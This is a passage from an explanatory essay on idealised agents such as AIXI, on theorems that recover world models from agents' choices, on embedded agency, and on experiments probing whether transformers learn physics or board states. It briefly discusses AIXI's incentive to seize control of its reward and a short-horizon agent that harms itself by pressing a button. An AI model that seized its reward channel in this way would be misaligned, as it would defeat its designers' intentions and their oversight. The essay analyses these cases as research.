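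The approach also allows some goals whose value no program could calculate from a complete history. In one of Demski's examples, pressing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads through the history day by day will never finish if nobody presses the button, so it can never return −10. Valuing the present situation is much easier. If the agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it will eventually press the button, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is less than the 10 it gets by pressing the button now. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI excludes this goal because the utility function isn't continuous.

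A critical reviewer of the essay agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem for utility functions over physical worlds, but found only a hint of a solution in the essay. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values. The reviewer also doubted that the approach makes goals like the button much easier to handle. If a randomly chosen program decides when somebody presses the button, no algorithm can compute the probability that anyone ever presses it. The reviewer suggested another way to deal with ontology, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary probabilities. Demski later acknowledged that he had set up a false dichotomy. He had wanted to make separate points about beliefs, values and computability, and an agent could value complete worlds without being able to compute those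 values.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

None of these results shows that an agent has learned anything true. Under Savage's theorem, an agent can count as having beliefs even if its picture of the world is completely wrong. An older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), shows that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system it controls in a fixed way. The response could be the same in every state, as with a heater that is always on. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, this is much weaker than what the theorem supposedly shows, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

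Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it can cope with changes to its environment without retraining. Their agent makes a single decision using partial information, and the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine how good it was. A doctor who estimates patients' risks from their symptoms is roughly in this position. Researchers who know the agent's utility function then change the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a set value, and tell the agent what they changed. They can also choose between several changes at random, with known probabilities.

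Suppose a furnace makes a diamond with probability $q$ when it is on, and an optimal agent bets on whether there is a diamond in the tray. Researchers want to find $q$ by watching the bets. They tell the agent that they will turn the furnace on with probability $p$ and otherwise empty the tray. A diamond is more likely than not if $pq$ is above 0.5. If the agent starts betting on a diamond when $p$ reaches 0.625, $q$ must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

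The theorem extends this method to the whole environment. If the agent decides optimally under every change of this kind, its decisions reveal the causal diagram and probabilities for everything that influences its utility. This holds for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when one variable makes another more erratic without changing its average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal utility, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and the diagram may omit weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

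The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions alter the environment, such as a robot that makes diamonds, although Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such agents.

### Recovering a model from goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do act on their environment. The environment stays the same while the goal varies. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal up to a certain length $n$, the agent's probability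 of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability.

To recover the model, the researchers give the agent goals that amount to bets on what its actions will do. Suppose "Build" makes a diamond with a probability of 0.7, which the researchers don't know. They ask the agent to use "Build" ten times and to bet beforehand on whether it will succeed at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, an optimal agent chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of about 0.65. When $r$ is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a probability of about 0.62. These two choices show that the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Goals with more attempts would narrow the range.

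If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then for goals longer than one step

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P$ = 0.7, $\delta$ = 0.1 and $n$ = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent succeeded only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit would rise to only about 0.09. An agent that can achieve long goals even moderately well must therefore have learned a good deal about the probabilities, but it may not know about rare events. If "Build" has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the bench, the permitted error with $\delta$ = 0.1 and the same $n$ is about 0.015, so the agent could treat this as impossible.

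Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot that cares only about the next step has to know that "Build" is more likely to produce a diamond than "Cover", but not how much more likely. Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

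### Hidden states and randomness

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't observe everything. The agent must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because an agent could reach half by tossing a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

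Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. Suppose the chance of success is 0.7. An optimal agent would choose three successes in a row (probability 0.343) over a single failure (0.3), but it would choose the single failure over four successes in a row (0.24). From these two choices, we can infer that the chance of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

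Cifuentes finds the result for hidden states somewhat counterintuitive, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals are about the real states. An agent can reach such a goal without knowing that it has, and the best policy in the proof mostly moves at random after the first choice. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The two kinds of goal differ in the same way as asking a robot for a diamond on the bench and asking it for a picture of one. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

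*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tests, each of which is a bet about future observations. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.8. The best policy always bets on it and wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets against it a fifth of the time wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, which is 15% below the best. An agent with a small average shortfall must therefore bet on the likelier outcome most of the time, except where the odds are nearly even.

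This gives the agent a reason to remember what it has done. Suppose a robot's camera shows a diamond, and the robot must bet on whether it will still show one after someone clears the lens. If the robot built the diamond, the answer is probably yes, and if it covered the lens with a photograph, the answer is no. To bet well in both cases, the robot must distinguish them even though the picture is the same.

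Ordinary bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent bets the same way whether an outcome's chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi shows that researchers can recover the probabilities by letting the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. But even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened in a particular attempt if the agent had acted differently.

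### Which ontology do these theorems fix?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" remains ambiguous, since people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions. In the theorems of Richens and colleagues, it means a table of probabilities for moving between states that the researchers choose. If one of those states is "there is a diamond on the bench", the theorem shows that the agent's choices carry information about how likely its actions are to produce that state, but it doesn't show that the agent has a variable for diamonds.

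The researchers also write the goals in terms of these states, so the theorem starts with an agent that already responds correctly to "put a diamond on the bench". Yudkowsky's problem was how to create such an agent. The states may also be coarse, and a table that treats all diamonds alike wouldn't show whether the agent thinks of them as atoms or as quantum fields. Even with detailed states, if each one combines two variables, the transition probabilities usually don't show which variable affects the other within a single time step. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem can recover the direction of influence, because its agent has to cope with direct changes to each variable.

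Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the information, or that the agent plans with it. The information is in the agent's policy as a whole, so extracting it requires asking the agent a great many questions. They also describe a variant in which the agent chooses well according to its own model, which may be false. The same questions then recover that model. This variant is closer to Savage's theorem, but it doesn't require the agent to rank all its options or be perfectly consistent.

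Nayebi gives a condition under which two agents would divide up their experience in the same way. Both must do well on the same tests and remember only the differences that the tests require. Their memories then match, apart from the labels. Real agents may well remember more than that, and no result of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes things when its tasks don't depend on the difference. If no test depended on whether a gem was diamond or moissanite, we couldn't infer from a perfect score how the agent represented either of them.

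### Treating a system as if it were an agent

The utility theorems start from preferences and the world-model theorems from success at known goals, but an observer of an unfamiliar machine may have only its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people can take an "intentional stance" towards a system, treating it as having beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express this idea mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by how it would respond to any series of inputs. An observer may then attribute a goal and an imagined environment to the system if its behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal in that environment. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and doesn't have to resemble the real one.

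McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. If a system never behaves randomly, it also has an interpretation in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. In this interpretation, the system believes that doing anything else would make success permanently impossible. This is similar to Shah's argument, except that the observer now invents the beliefs as well as the goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an interpretation would often be useful, and their theory doesn't yet include a way to tell which interpretations are better than others.

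The theory also shows that beliefs can be hard to separate from goals. Suppose a robot needs to make at least one diamond. Its first attempt has a 0.9 chance of success, but the robot can't see the result. Its next action can matter only if the first attempt failed, so the best policy is to act as if it did. An observer could predict this behaviour equally well by assuming that the robot believes the attempt failed, or that it thinks the attempt probably succeeded but cares only about the case where it failed.

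### Does the ideal tell us about limited agents?

Richard Ngo has criticised what he calls strong Bayesianism, the view that an ideal Bayesian agent is a good guide to how real, limited minds reason or should reason. He dislikes the term "boundedly rational" because it presents real minds as restricted versions of the ideal. He compares this to studying infinitely large animals to learn what "boundedly sized" animals have in common.

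One critic replied that researchers need models of beliefs and preferences to define ideas such as a social dilemma or a costly signal, and that these models are useful for many systems that aren't internally Bayesian. The critic also suggested that designers could make agents safer by having them express their beliefs and preferences as explicit probabilities and utilities in a few important situations. Ngo agreed that the ideas from game theory were indispensable, but not that researchers had to state them so precisely. He compared the critic's position to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

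McGregor and colleagues discuss a problem in which an agent's limitation changes what kind of behaviour is best. In a simple version, a driver has to take the second exit from a road, but the exits look identical and the driver can't remember passing the first. A driver who always turns off takes the wrong exit, and one who never turns off misses both. Turning off with a probability of 0.5 at each exit gives a 1 in 4 chance of success, which is the best possible. An ideal agent with a memory would never need to act at random here, so studying it would lead to the wrong advice for the forgetful driver.

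Ngo's criticism applies less to the newer theorems about world models, because they directly cover agents that make mistakes and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. There is no equivalent theorem for utility functions. An agent that carries out any goal its users give it has to know a lot about its environment, but it doesn't need a fixed goal of its own.

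## What can an agent with unlimited computing power, standing outside its world, teach us?

Ngo's comparison with infinitely large animals fits AIXI and the diamond maximiser, since nobody could build a computer big enough for either. Yudkowsky thinks such agents are worth studying anyway. In what he calls unbounded analysis, researchers first ask how a program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and only later consider how much it would need. His chess example begins more than a century before Shannon's program.

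### Poe and Shannon

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, supposedly an automatic chess player. He argued correctly that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. In arithmetic each step follows necessarily from the last, so a machine like Charles Babbage's can carry out the steps with gears. But in chess the position doesn't determine the opponent's next move, so Poe thought gears couldn't play the game.

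Shannon's exhaustive search considers every possible reply, so the program never has to predict which move its opponent will choose. The tree of legal chess games is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program labels each finished game as a win, draw or loss for White, then works backwards to label earlier positions. If it is White's turn, the position is a win for White if at least one move leads to a win for White. If it is Black's turn, the position is a win for White only if every move does.

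Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible chess games. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than $10^{100}$ years. He therefore suggested searching only part of the tree and judging unfinished positions by counting the pieces. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 depended on further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees at least a draw and is considering another. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without checking Black's other replies. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same result as the full search with much less computation.

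### What success and failure imply

Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so if no program could do a task with unlimited computing power, no practical program could do it either. Finding a program that succeeds with unlimited computing power does not guarantee that a practical one will follow soon. In chess, 47 years passed between Shannon's search and Deep Blue.

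When researchers can't write a program even in outline, they usually haven't proved that it is impossible. Yudkowsky infers that they are confused about what the task involves, as Poe was about chess. This conclusion is about the researchers' understanding, and a new idea can overturn it.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an example of the stronger result, a proof. People and AI systems, all perfectly rational and with unlimited computing power, exchange messages until they nearly agree on how well a task is likely to turn out. In Nayebi's procedure, the number of messages can grow in proportion to the number of states the task could be in, and a task described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. Nayebi also proves a lower limit on how much they must communicate when there are very large numbers of tasks or agents. Agents with limited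 computing power face the same barrier, and in Nayebi's analysis they take much longer to agree.

John Wentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020) explains why researchers might set aside limits on computing power. Someone planning a long drive in a petrol car can choose the route first, because petrol stations are everywhere, whereas the driver of an electric car might have to plan around charging points. Wentworth treats computing power and data like petrol, because both are growing quickly. To find the hard parts of AI alignment, he asks what would still go wrong if an AI could make the best possible predictions from its data.

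A fully specified agent also lets people work out exactly what it would do, because terms such as "looking ahead" have a fixed meaning. Soares describes a version of AIXI that looks $h$ steps ahead and can press a button. Each press reduces its reward by 1 immediately, raises it by 10 after $h$ steps, and reduces it by 100 one step after that. The last loss is always just beyond the agent's horizon when it decides, so it calculates a net gain of 9 from each press when the true result is a net loss of 91. It therefore keeps pressing indefinitely.

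### Unlimited computing power is only one assumption

The agents in these thought experiments often have other unrealistic advantages as well.

| Assumption | Shannon's chess program | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Knows how its environment works | Yes, it has the rules | No, it has to learn |
| Can simulate its whole environment | Yes | Yes, for every environment it considers |
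| The environment waits while it calculates | Yes | Yes |
| Separate from its environment except for an input and an output | Yes | Yes |

The argument from failure works for computing power because a program that needs only a small computer will also run on a large one. It doesn't automatically work for the sealed boundary. An agent inside its world might learn about atoms by examining its own circuits, for example, but a sealed agent's circuits aren't in its world. An embedded agent might therefore solve a problem that a sealed agent can't.

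### Two ways to miss the problem

Yudkowsky warns that an analysis can simplify away the part of a problem that was confusing. Suppose researchers want to know how an agent could build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate each possible successor exactly and choose the one with the best results. But the agent would have to be larger than its successor, and the researchers want to understand agents that build successors at least as capable as themselves.

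Yudkowsky responds to the complaint by adding a requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. Researchers then studied agents that search for proofs about how their successors will behave. These agents also have unlimited computing power, but the problem is no longer trivial. A consistent logical system that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that relies on proofs can't simply trust a successor that uses the same system.

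An analysis can also hide the confusing part in a term that nobody has defined. Suppose an agent's actions might damage its own computer. Someone could add a term to the formula for an agent that values its observations:

$$V(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid e, a)\, U(x) + D(a)$$

Here $D(a)$ is supposed to be the expected utility of everything that action $a$ does to the agent's own hardware. The formula looks complete, but nobody has explained how to calculate $D$. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who writes a chess program's display and controls, uses random numbers for the quality of each move, and only then discovers that nobody knows how to write the part that judges moves. He thinks people can often discover this sooner by trying to outline the program on a whiteboard. A warning sign of either mistake is that the paper was very easy to write.

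### A predictor that rules out its own world

The Cartesian boundary, which separates an agent from its world, is a good test of the method of studying idealised agents. Researchers can specify an excellent agent that sits behind this boundary, but they have no agreed specification for one that is part of its world and could destroy itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its own head. They lack, among other things, a theory of naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

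Limiting AIXI's computing power doesn't solve this. Soares considers a Solomonoff inductor, which predicts as AIXI does but takes no actions. Like AIXI-tl, it runs only programs below a certain length, each for at most $t$ steps between observations. Suppose $t$ is 1,000 and the inductor has 50 programs to run. If they all use their full time, the inductor needs at least 50,000 steps. A program that simulated the inductor's world would have to simulate the inductor too, so it would exceed the limit of 1,000. The inductor therefore assigns zero probability to the world it is in, and no evidence can raise that probability.

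Raising the limit doesn't help. If $t$ were 50,000, the same inductor would need at least 2.5 million steps. It might still predict its camera's pictures well using a false hypothesis, as AIXI-atomic did.

Soares lists three questions that a theory of naturalised induction would have to answer. The first is which worlds an agent should consider, since most programs don't contain that agent. The second is how to score the agent's predictions, since it might build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. The third is how to weigh the possible worlds by simplicity. Solomonoff's theory answers all three clearly, but only for a predictor outside its world.

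### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a game to show what the boundary leaves out. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one with action P, or break the box open and take all ten with action X. Action X requires the agent to reverse a hash, a scrambling function designed to be very hard to undo, and the calculation produces heat. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes.

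| What the agent does | Final action | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize without a long calculation | P | 1 |
| Works on the hash, overheats and gives up | P | 0 |
| Reverses the hash but overheats | X | 0 |
| Reverses the hash and stays cool | X | 10 |

The result of this game depends on how the agent reached its decision. The same action P earns 1 prize in the first row and 0 in the second, so no environment in AIXI's theory can represent the game.

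Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability $q$ of reversing the hash without overheating. Trying is worth $10q$ and taking one prize is worth 1, so it should try if $q$ is above 0.1. But $q$ depends on the agent's processor and program, and estimating it also produces heat.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation. The paper instead describes agents that can do only a limited amount of work, which they must divide among reading observations, choosing what to compute and updating beliefs. Such an agent could consider how much work further thinking would use, but a full account of the Heating Up game would also need a model of how the agent's work heats the box.

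Real machines can also have connections that their designers didn't plan. Soares cites an automated search that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

### Putting the agent inside

Demski and Garrabrant group difficulties like these under the name embedded agency. An embedded agent can't treat its environment as a function that takes its actions as input, and has to reason about itself as something made of parts. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* divides the subject into four areas: how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can hand over to a more capable successor, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it.

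Decisions are difficult because an agent has to compare several possible actions but will take only one. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and acts on what it can prove. If it is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because any "if" statement with a false condition is true. An agent that proves this statement before it proves that the $10 is better will take the $5, and its choice makes the statement true. The agent needs a better account of what would have happened if it had acted differently, and unlimited time to search for proofs doesn't provide one.

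### Utility over computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021) start *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* by criticising how Cartesian agents describe the world. The laws of physics don't specify which part of the universe is the agent's camera, so a Cartesian hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" to translate physical states into observations. This can make the agent give its own point of view too much importance. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera and every pixel turns black. That event is simple to describe in terms of observations, so a hypothesis in which the world changes completely whenever the pixels go black needs only a slightly longer program than one in which the world carries on as normal. The agent will therefore be less sure than it should be about what happens while the camera is covered.

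Kosoy and Appel define utility over the computations that the universe runs and their results. Each hypothesis can have its own physical ontology, but an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world carries out. Roughly, a calculator has multiplied 17 by 23 if its display would have to be different were the answer different. An agent can locate itself in the world by finding where its own program is running. For a diamond maximiser, the relevant computations would be simulations of the physics used to define diamond, so its utility function would remain defined if it adopted a new physical theory.

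Ordinary probabilities won't work here. An agent already certain of the answer to 17 × 23 would conclude that every universe was running the multiplication, since no universe would conflict with the answer. Kosoy and Appel instead use sets of probability distributions, which let an agent leave a question completely open, and they judge a policy by its worst case.

An odd consequence of the theory is the monotonicity principle, that running more computations never makes the world worse. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing both must be at least as good as seeing only one, and seeing neither must be worst. A diamond maximiser could accept this, because more diamond is always at least as good, but someone who thinks some lives are worse than no life at all couldn't. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory and has found no solution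 without strange philosophical drawbacks, but a year later still regarded the theory as the best available guess about naturalised induction.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

Another approach keeps more of AIXI but lets it consider worlds that contain agents like itself. In a game between two such agents, each agent's hypotheses should include the other's actual strategy, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the agents' strategies depend on their hypotheses. If we add the second agent's strategy to the first agent's hypotheses, the first agent's best response may change. The second agent's hypotheses must then include this new strategy, which may in turn change the second agent's own strategy.

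Researchers avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program asks what it will do and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. Wyeth, Hutter and two colleagues use such oracles in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Even without knowing a game's rules in advance, their agents can learn to play close to an equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy. The strategies are limit-computable, which means a program could produce guesses that approach the right answer, although nobody might know how close the guesses were. The same methods give an agent consistent beliefs about its own policy.

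*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having each agent predict its own actions together with everything else. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, so its choices can be evidence about other agents. Suppose two similar agents play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If $c$ is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, the expected payoff is $3c$ for cooperating and $5(1-c) + c$ for defecting, so cooperation is better if $c$ is above about 0.71. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own would always defect.

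Treating actions as evidence can also trap an agent. It may believe that departing from its usual policy would show that it lived in a universe with little reward. It would then never try anything else, so it would never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any given policy, some starting beliefs can make an agent stick to it in this way, provided that neither the policy nor the environment is random.

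These agents are also uncomputable, and they must all use the same oracle, which makes their predictions consistent in advance. Meulemans and colleagues think practical approximations would probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or decision-making.

### When can a false assumption be removed?

Scientists often rely on assumptions they know to be false. Galileo studied motion as if there were no friction or air resistance, and later physicists could add them back as corrections. The philosopher Ernan McMullin named this Galilean idealisation. Shannon's assumption of unlimited computing power was similar. Later programs searched less of the tree and used better estimates, but they were still designed to find the moves a complete search would choose.

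An ideal case can differ from every case that approaches it. The philosopher John Norton gives the example of a ball of radius 1 stretched along one axis while its waist stays the same. As the ball gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume falls from 3 towards about 2.36, but an infinitely long version would be a cylinder, with a ratio of 2. The time-limited inductor also always differs from its ideal. The unlimited version includes every computable world. With enough time, the limited one can include any particular world that doesn't depend on the inductor's own limits, but the world that contains the inductor always exceeds its time limit.

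The assumption of a sealed boundary is harder to correct than the assumption of no friction. In the Heating Up game, reward isn't a function of the agent's actions, so slightly adjusting such a function wouldn't help. The boundary is also connected to unlimited computing power, because the box in the game reacts to heat from the agent's calculations. An agent inside its world could still open the box safely if its calculations produced no heat. Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles is an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. For example, it's unclear how this agent would treat improvements to itself, since it doesn't need a faster processor.

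A model that makes too few assumptions can leave us with little theory. In a 2012 model by Orseau and Ring, the agent is a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is useful, because it assumes so little.

Some models are useful even if nobody can correct their assumptions. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins could become sharply segregated even if each needed only about a third of its neighbours to match. This shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but only historical evidence could show that it arose that way in a particular city. Philosophers call this kind of account a how-possibly explanation. AIXI's incentive to seize control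 of its reward similarly shows how an agent could be extremely good at getting reward without doing what its designers wanted, though whether a particular machine would do the same depends on how it works.

### Objections and replies

A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that some failures may be quirks of an ideal algorithm. For example, a Solomonoff inductor might give weight to universes whose inhabitants were trying to manipulate its predictions. No existing system has this problem, and practical systems might never have it. Wentworth replied that unlimited computing power allows researchers to use Solomonoff induction but doesn't require it. If they can avoid the failure by using something else, the problem is easy. It is a good candidate for a hard problem only if they know of no solution. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that one ideal agent's failure isn't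 enough to show that a problem is hard.

Yudkowsky hopes that real agents will become more like the ideal as they improve. Early chess programs had odd habits from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem simply to play good moves. But the rules of chess determine which moves are best, whereas the best action for AIXI also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Genewein and colleagues say this choice may matter in practice, though theorists often treat it as irrelevant.

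Another objection is that limits on computing power are too important to set aside. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently. They compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued for starting with the ideal anyway, because an algorithm that assumes unlimited computing power is often easier to find than a practical one and can then be a starting point for approximations.

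The theory may also arrive too late. If nobody can build powerful AI without understanding embedded agency, delaying the research does little harm. But if developers can build it without that understanding, and doing so leads to disaster, the research is urgent and would have to influence them before they finish.

Researchers can't run an unbounded program, so their mistakes about it are easier to miss. Outlining such a program can expose an undefined term, but it won't necessarily correct a false belief about what a well-defined program would do. For years, researchers generally assumed that AIXI would fail if it used one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter found that almost nobody had analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI.

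Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that simply repeats each action back to the agent as its next observation. A person would soon notice the pattern, but they proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer. This failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to confuse the agent, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also proved that joint AIXI can learn any computable environment without randomness if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

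## Do present AI systems resemble the idealised agent?

Researchers can't run AIXI, but they can run a neural network, read the numbers inside it and change them to see what happens. This lets them compare each part of the idealised agent with a real system. Most of the experiments use transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer learns to predict the next token in a sequence, where a token is, for example, a word or piece of a word. Its designers don't build in a world model or a utility function, so any it has must come from training.

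### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for.

The simulation used Newton's laws, under which a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned to use these laws. They reasoned that someone who knew Newton's laws could work out the forces on the planets from a few examples, so they trained the transformer further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

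They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The correct formula is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

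Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal move about 90% of the time. To test whether the networks had learned to track the board, the researchers labelled each possible board 0 or 1 at random, trained the networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether they gave the same output for different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on millions of games scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71. The first transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against the other's 0.84.

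The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were the same as those on the real one. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. A utility function that counted black pieces would therefore have had unreliable inputs, even though the network played legally.

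### Two models of the same orbit

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained and found a simpler reason for part of its failure. The network lacked an accurate map of space. The training data divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, so it had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to recover the coordinates from the network's representations of the tokens, but it reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances, so it couldn't calculate gravity.

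They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks predicted orbits well, but they still didn't represent forces precisely if they could see a long stretch of the orbit. Liu and colleagues then limited some networks to the two most recent positions, because Newton's laws need only those two. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position, $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $\vec{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the next position is approximately

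$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 and its acceleration towards the sun is also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). For its position 0.2 time units from now, the formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to calculate something like $\vec{a}_t$ to predict well, but one given a hundred could instead fit an ellipse to them and extend it, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton.

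Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity:

| Positions the network can see | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given a longer history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So a network may predict more accurately without using the variables that a physicist would expect. This is a small, working example of the problem of translating between world models. A utility function defined over forces would have a precise input in one of these networks and only an approximate one in the other. Liu and colleagues, who found ellipses because they thought to test for them, point out that probes also require researchers to know what they are looking for.

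### A map that the model doesn't use

These transformers learned about one kind of world during training, but a language model can also learn about a new world from its prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* builds on an experiment in which researchers place unrelated words on a grid that the model never sees. They make a list by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, then show the list to the model. As the list grows, the model's internal representations of neighbouring words move closer together, until they reflect the layout of the grid.

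Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use this map. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2. After the walk, they gave the model examples of a rule, such as pairs of words two steps apart in a certain direction, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid of words, the models were right about 40% of the time, and they generally did worse on larger grids. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so understanding the rule was not their main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the map largely "inert", meaning it is present in the network but has little effect on the answer. The leading reasoning models of the time, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better but were still unreliable.

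*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make models use the map more. Before the question, the researchers showed the model up to 32 worked examples from other worlds, each with its own walk, arrangement of words and correct answers. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tried. It rose even when the example worlds had a different shape from the one in the question, so the models weren't just copying.

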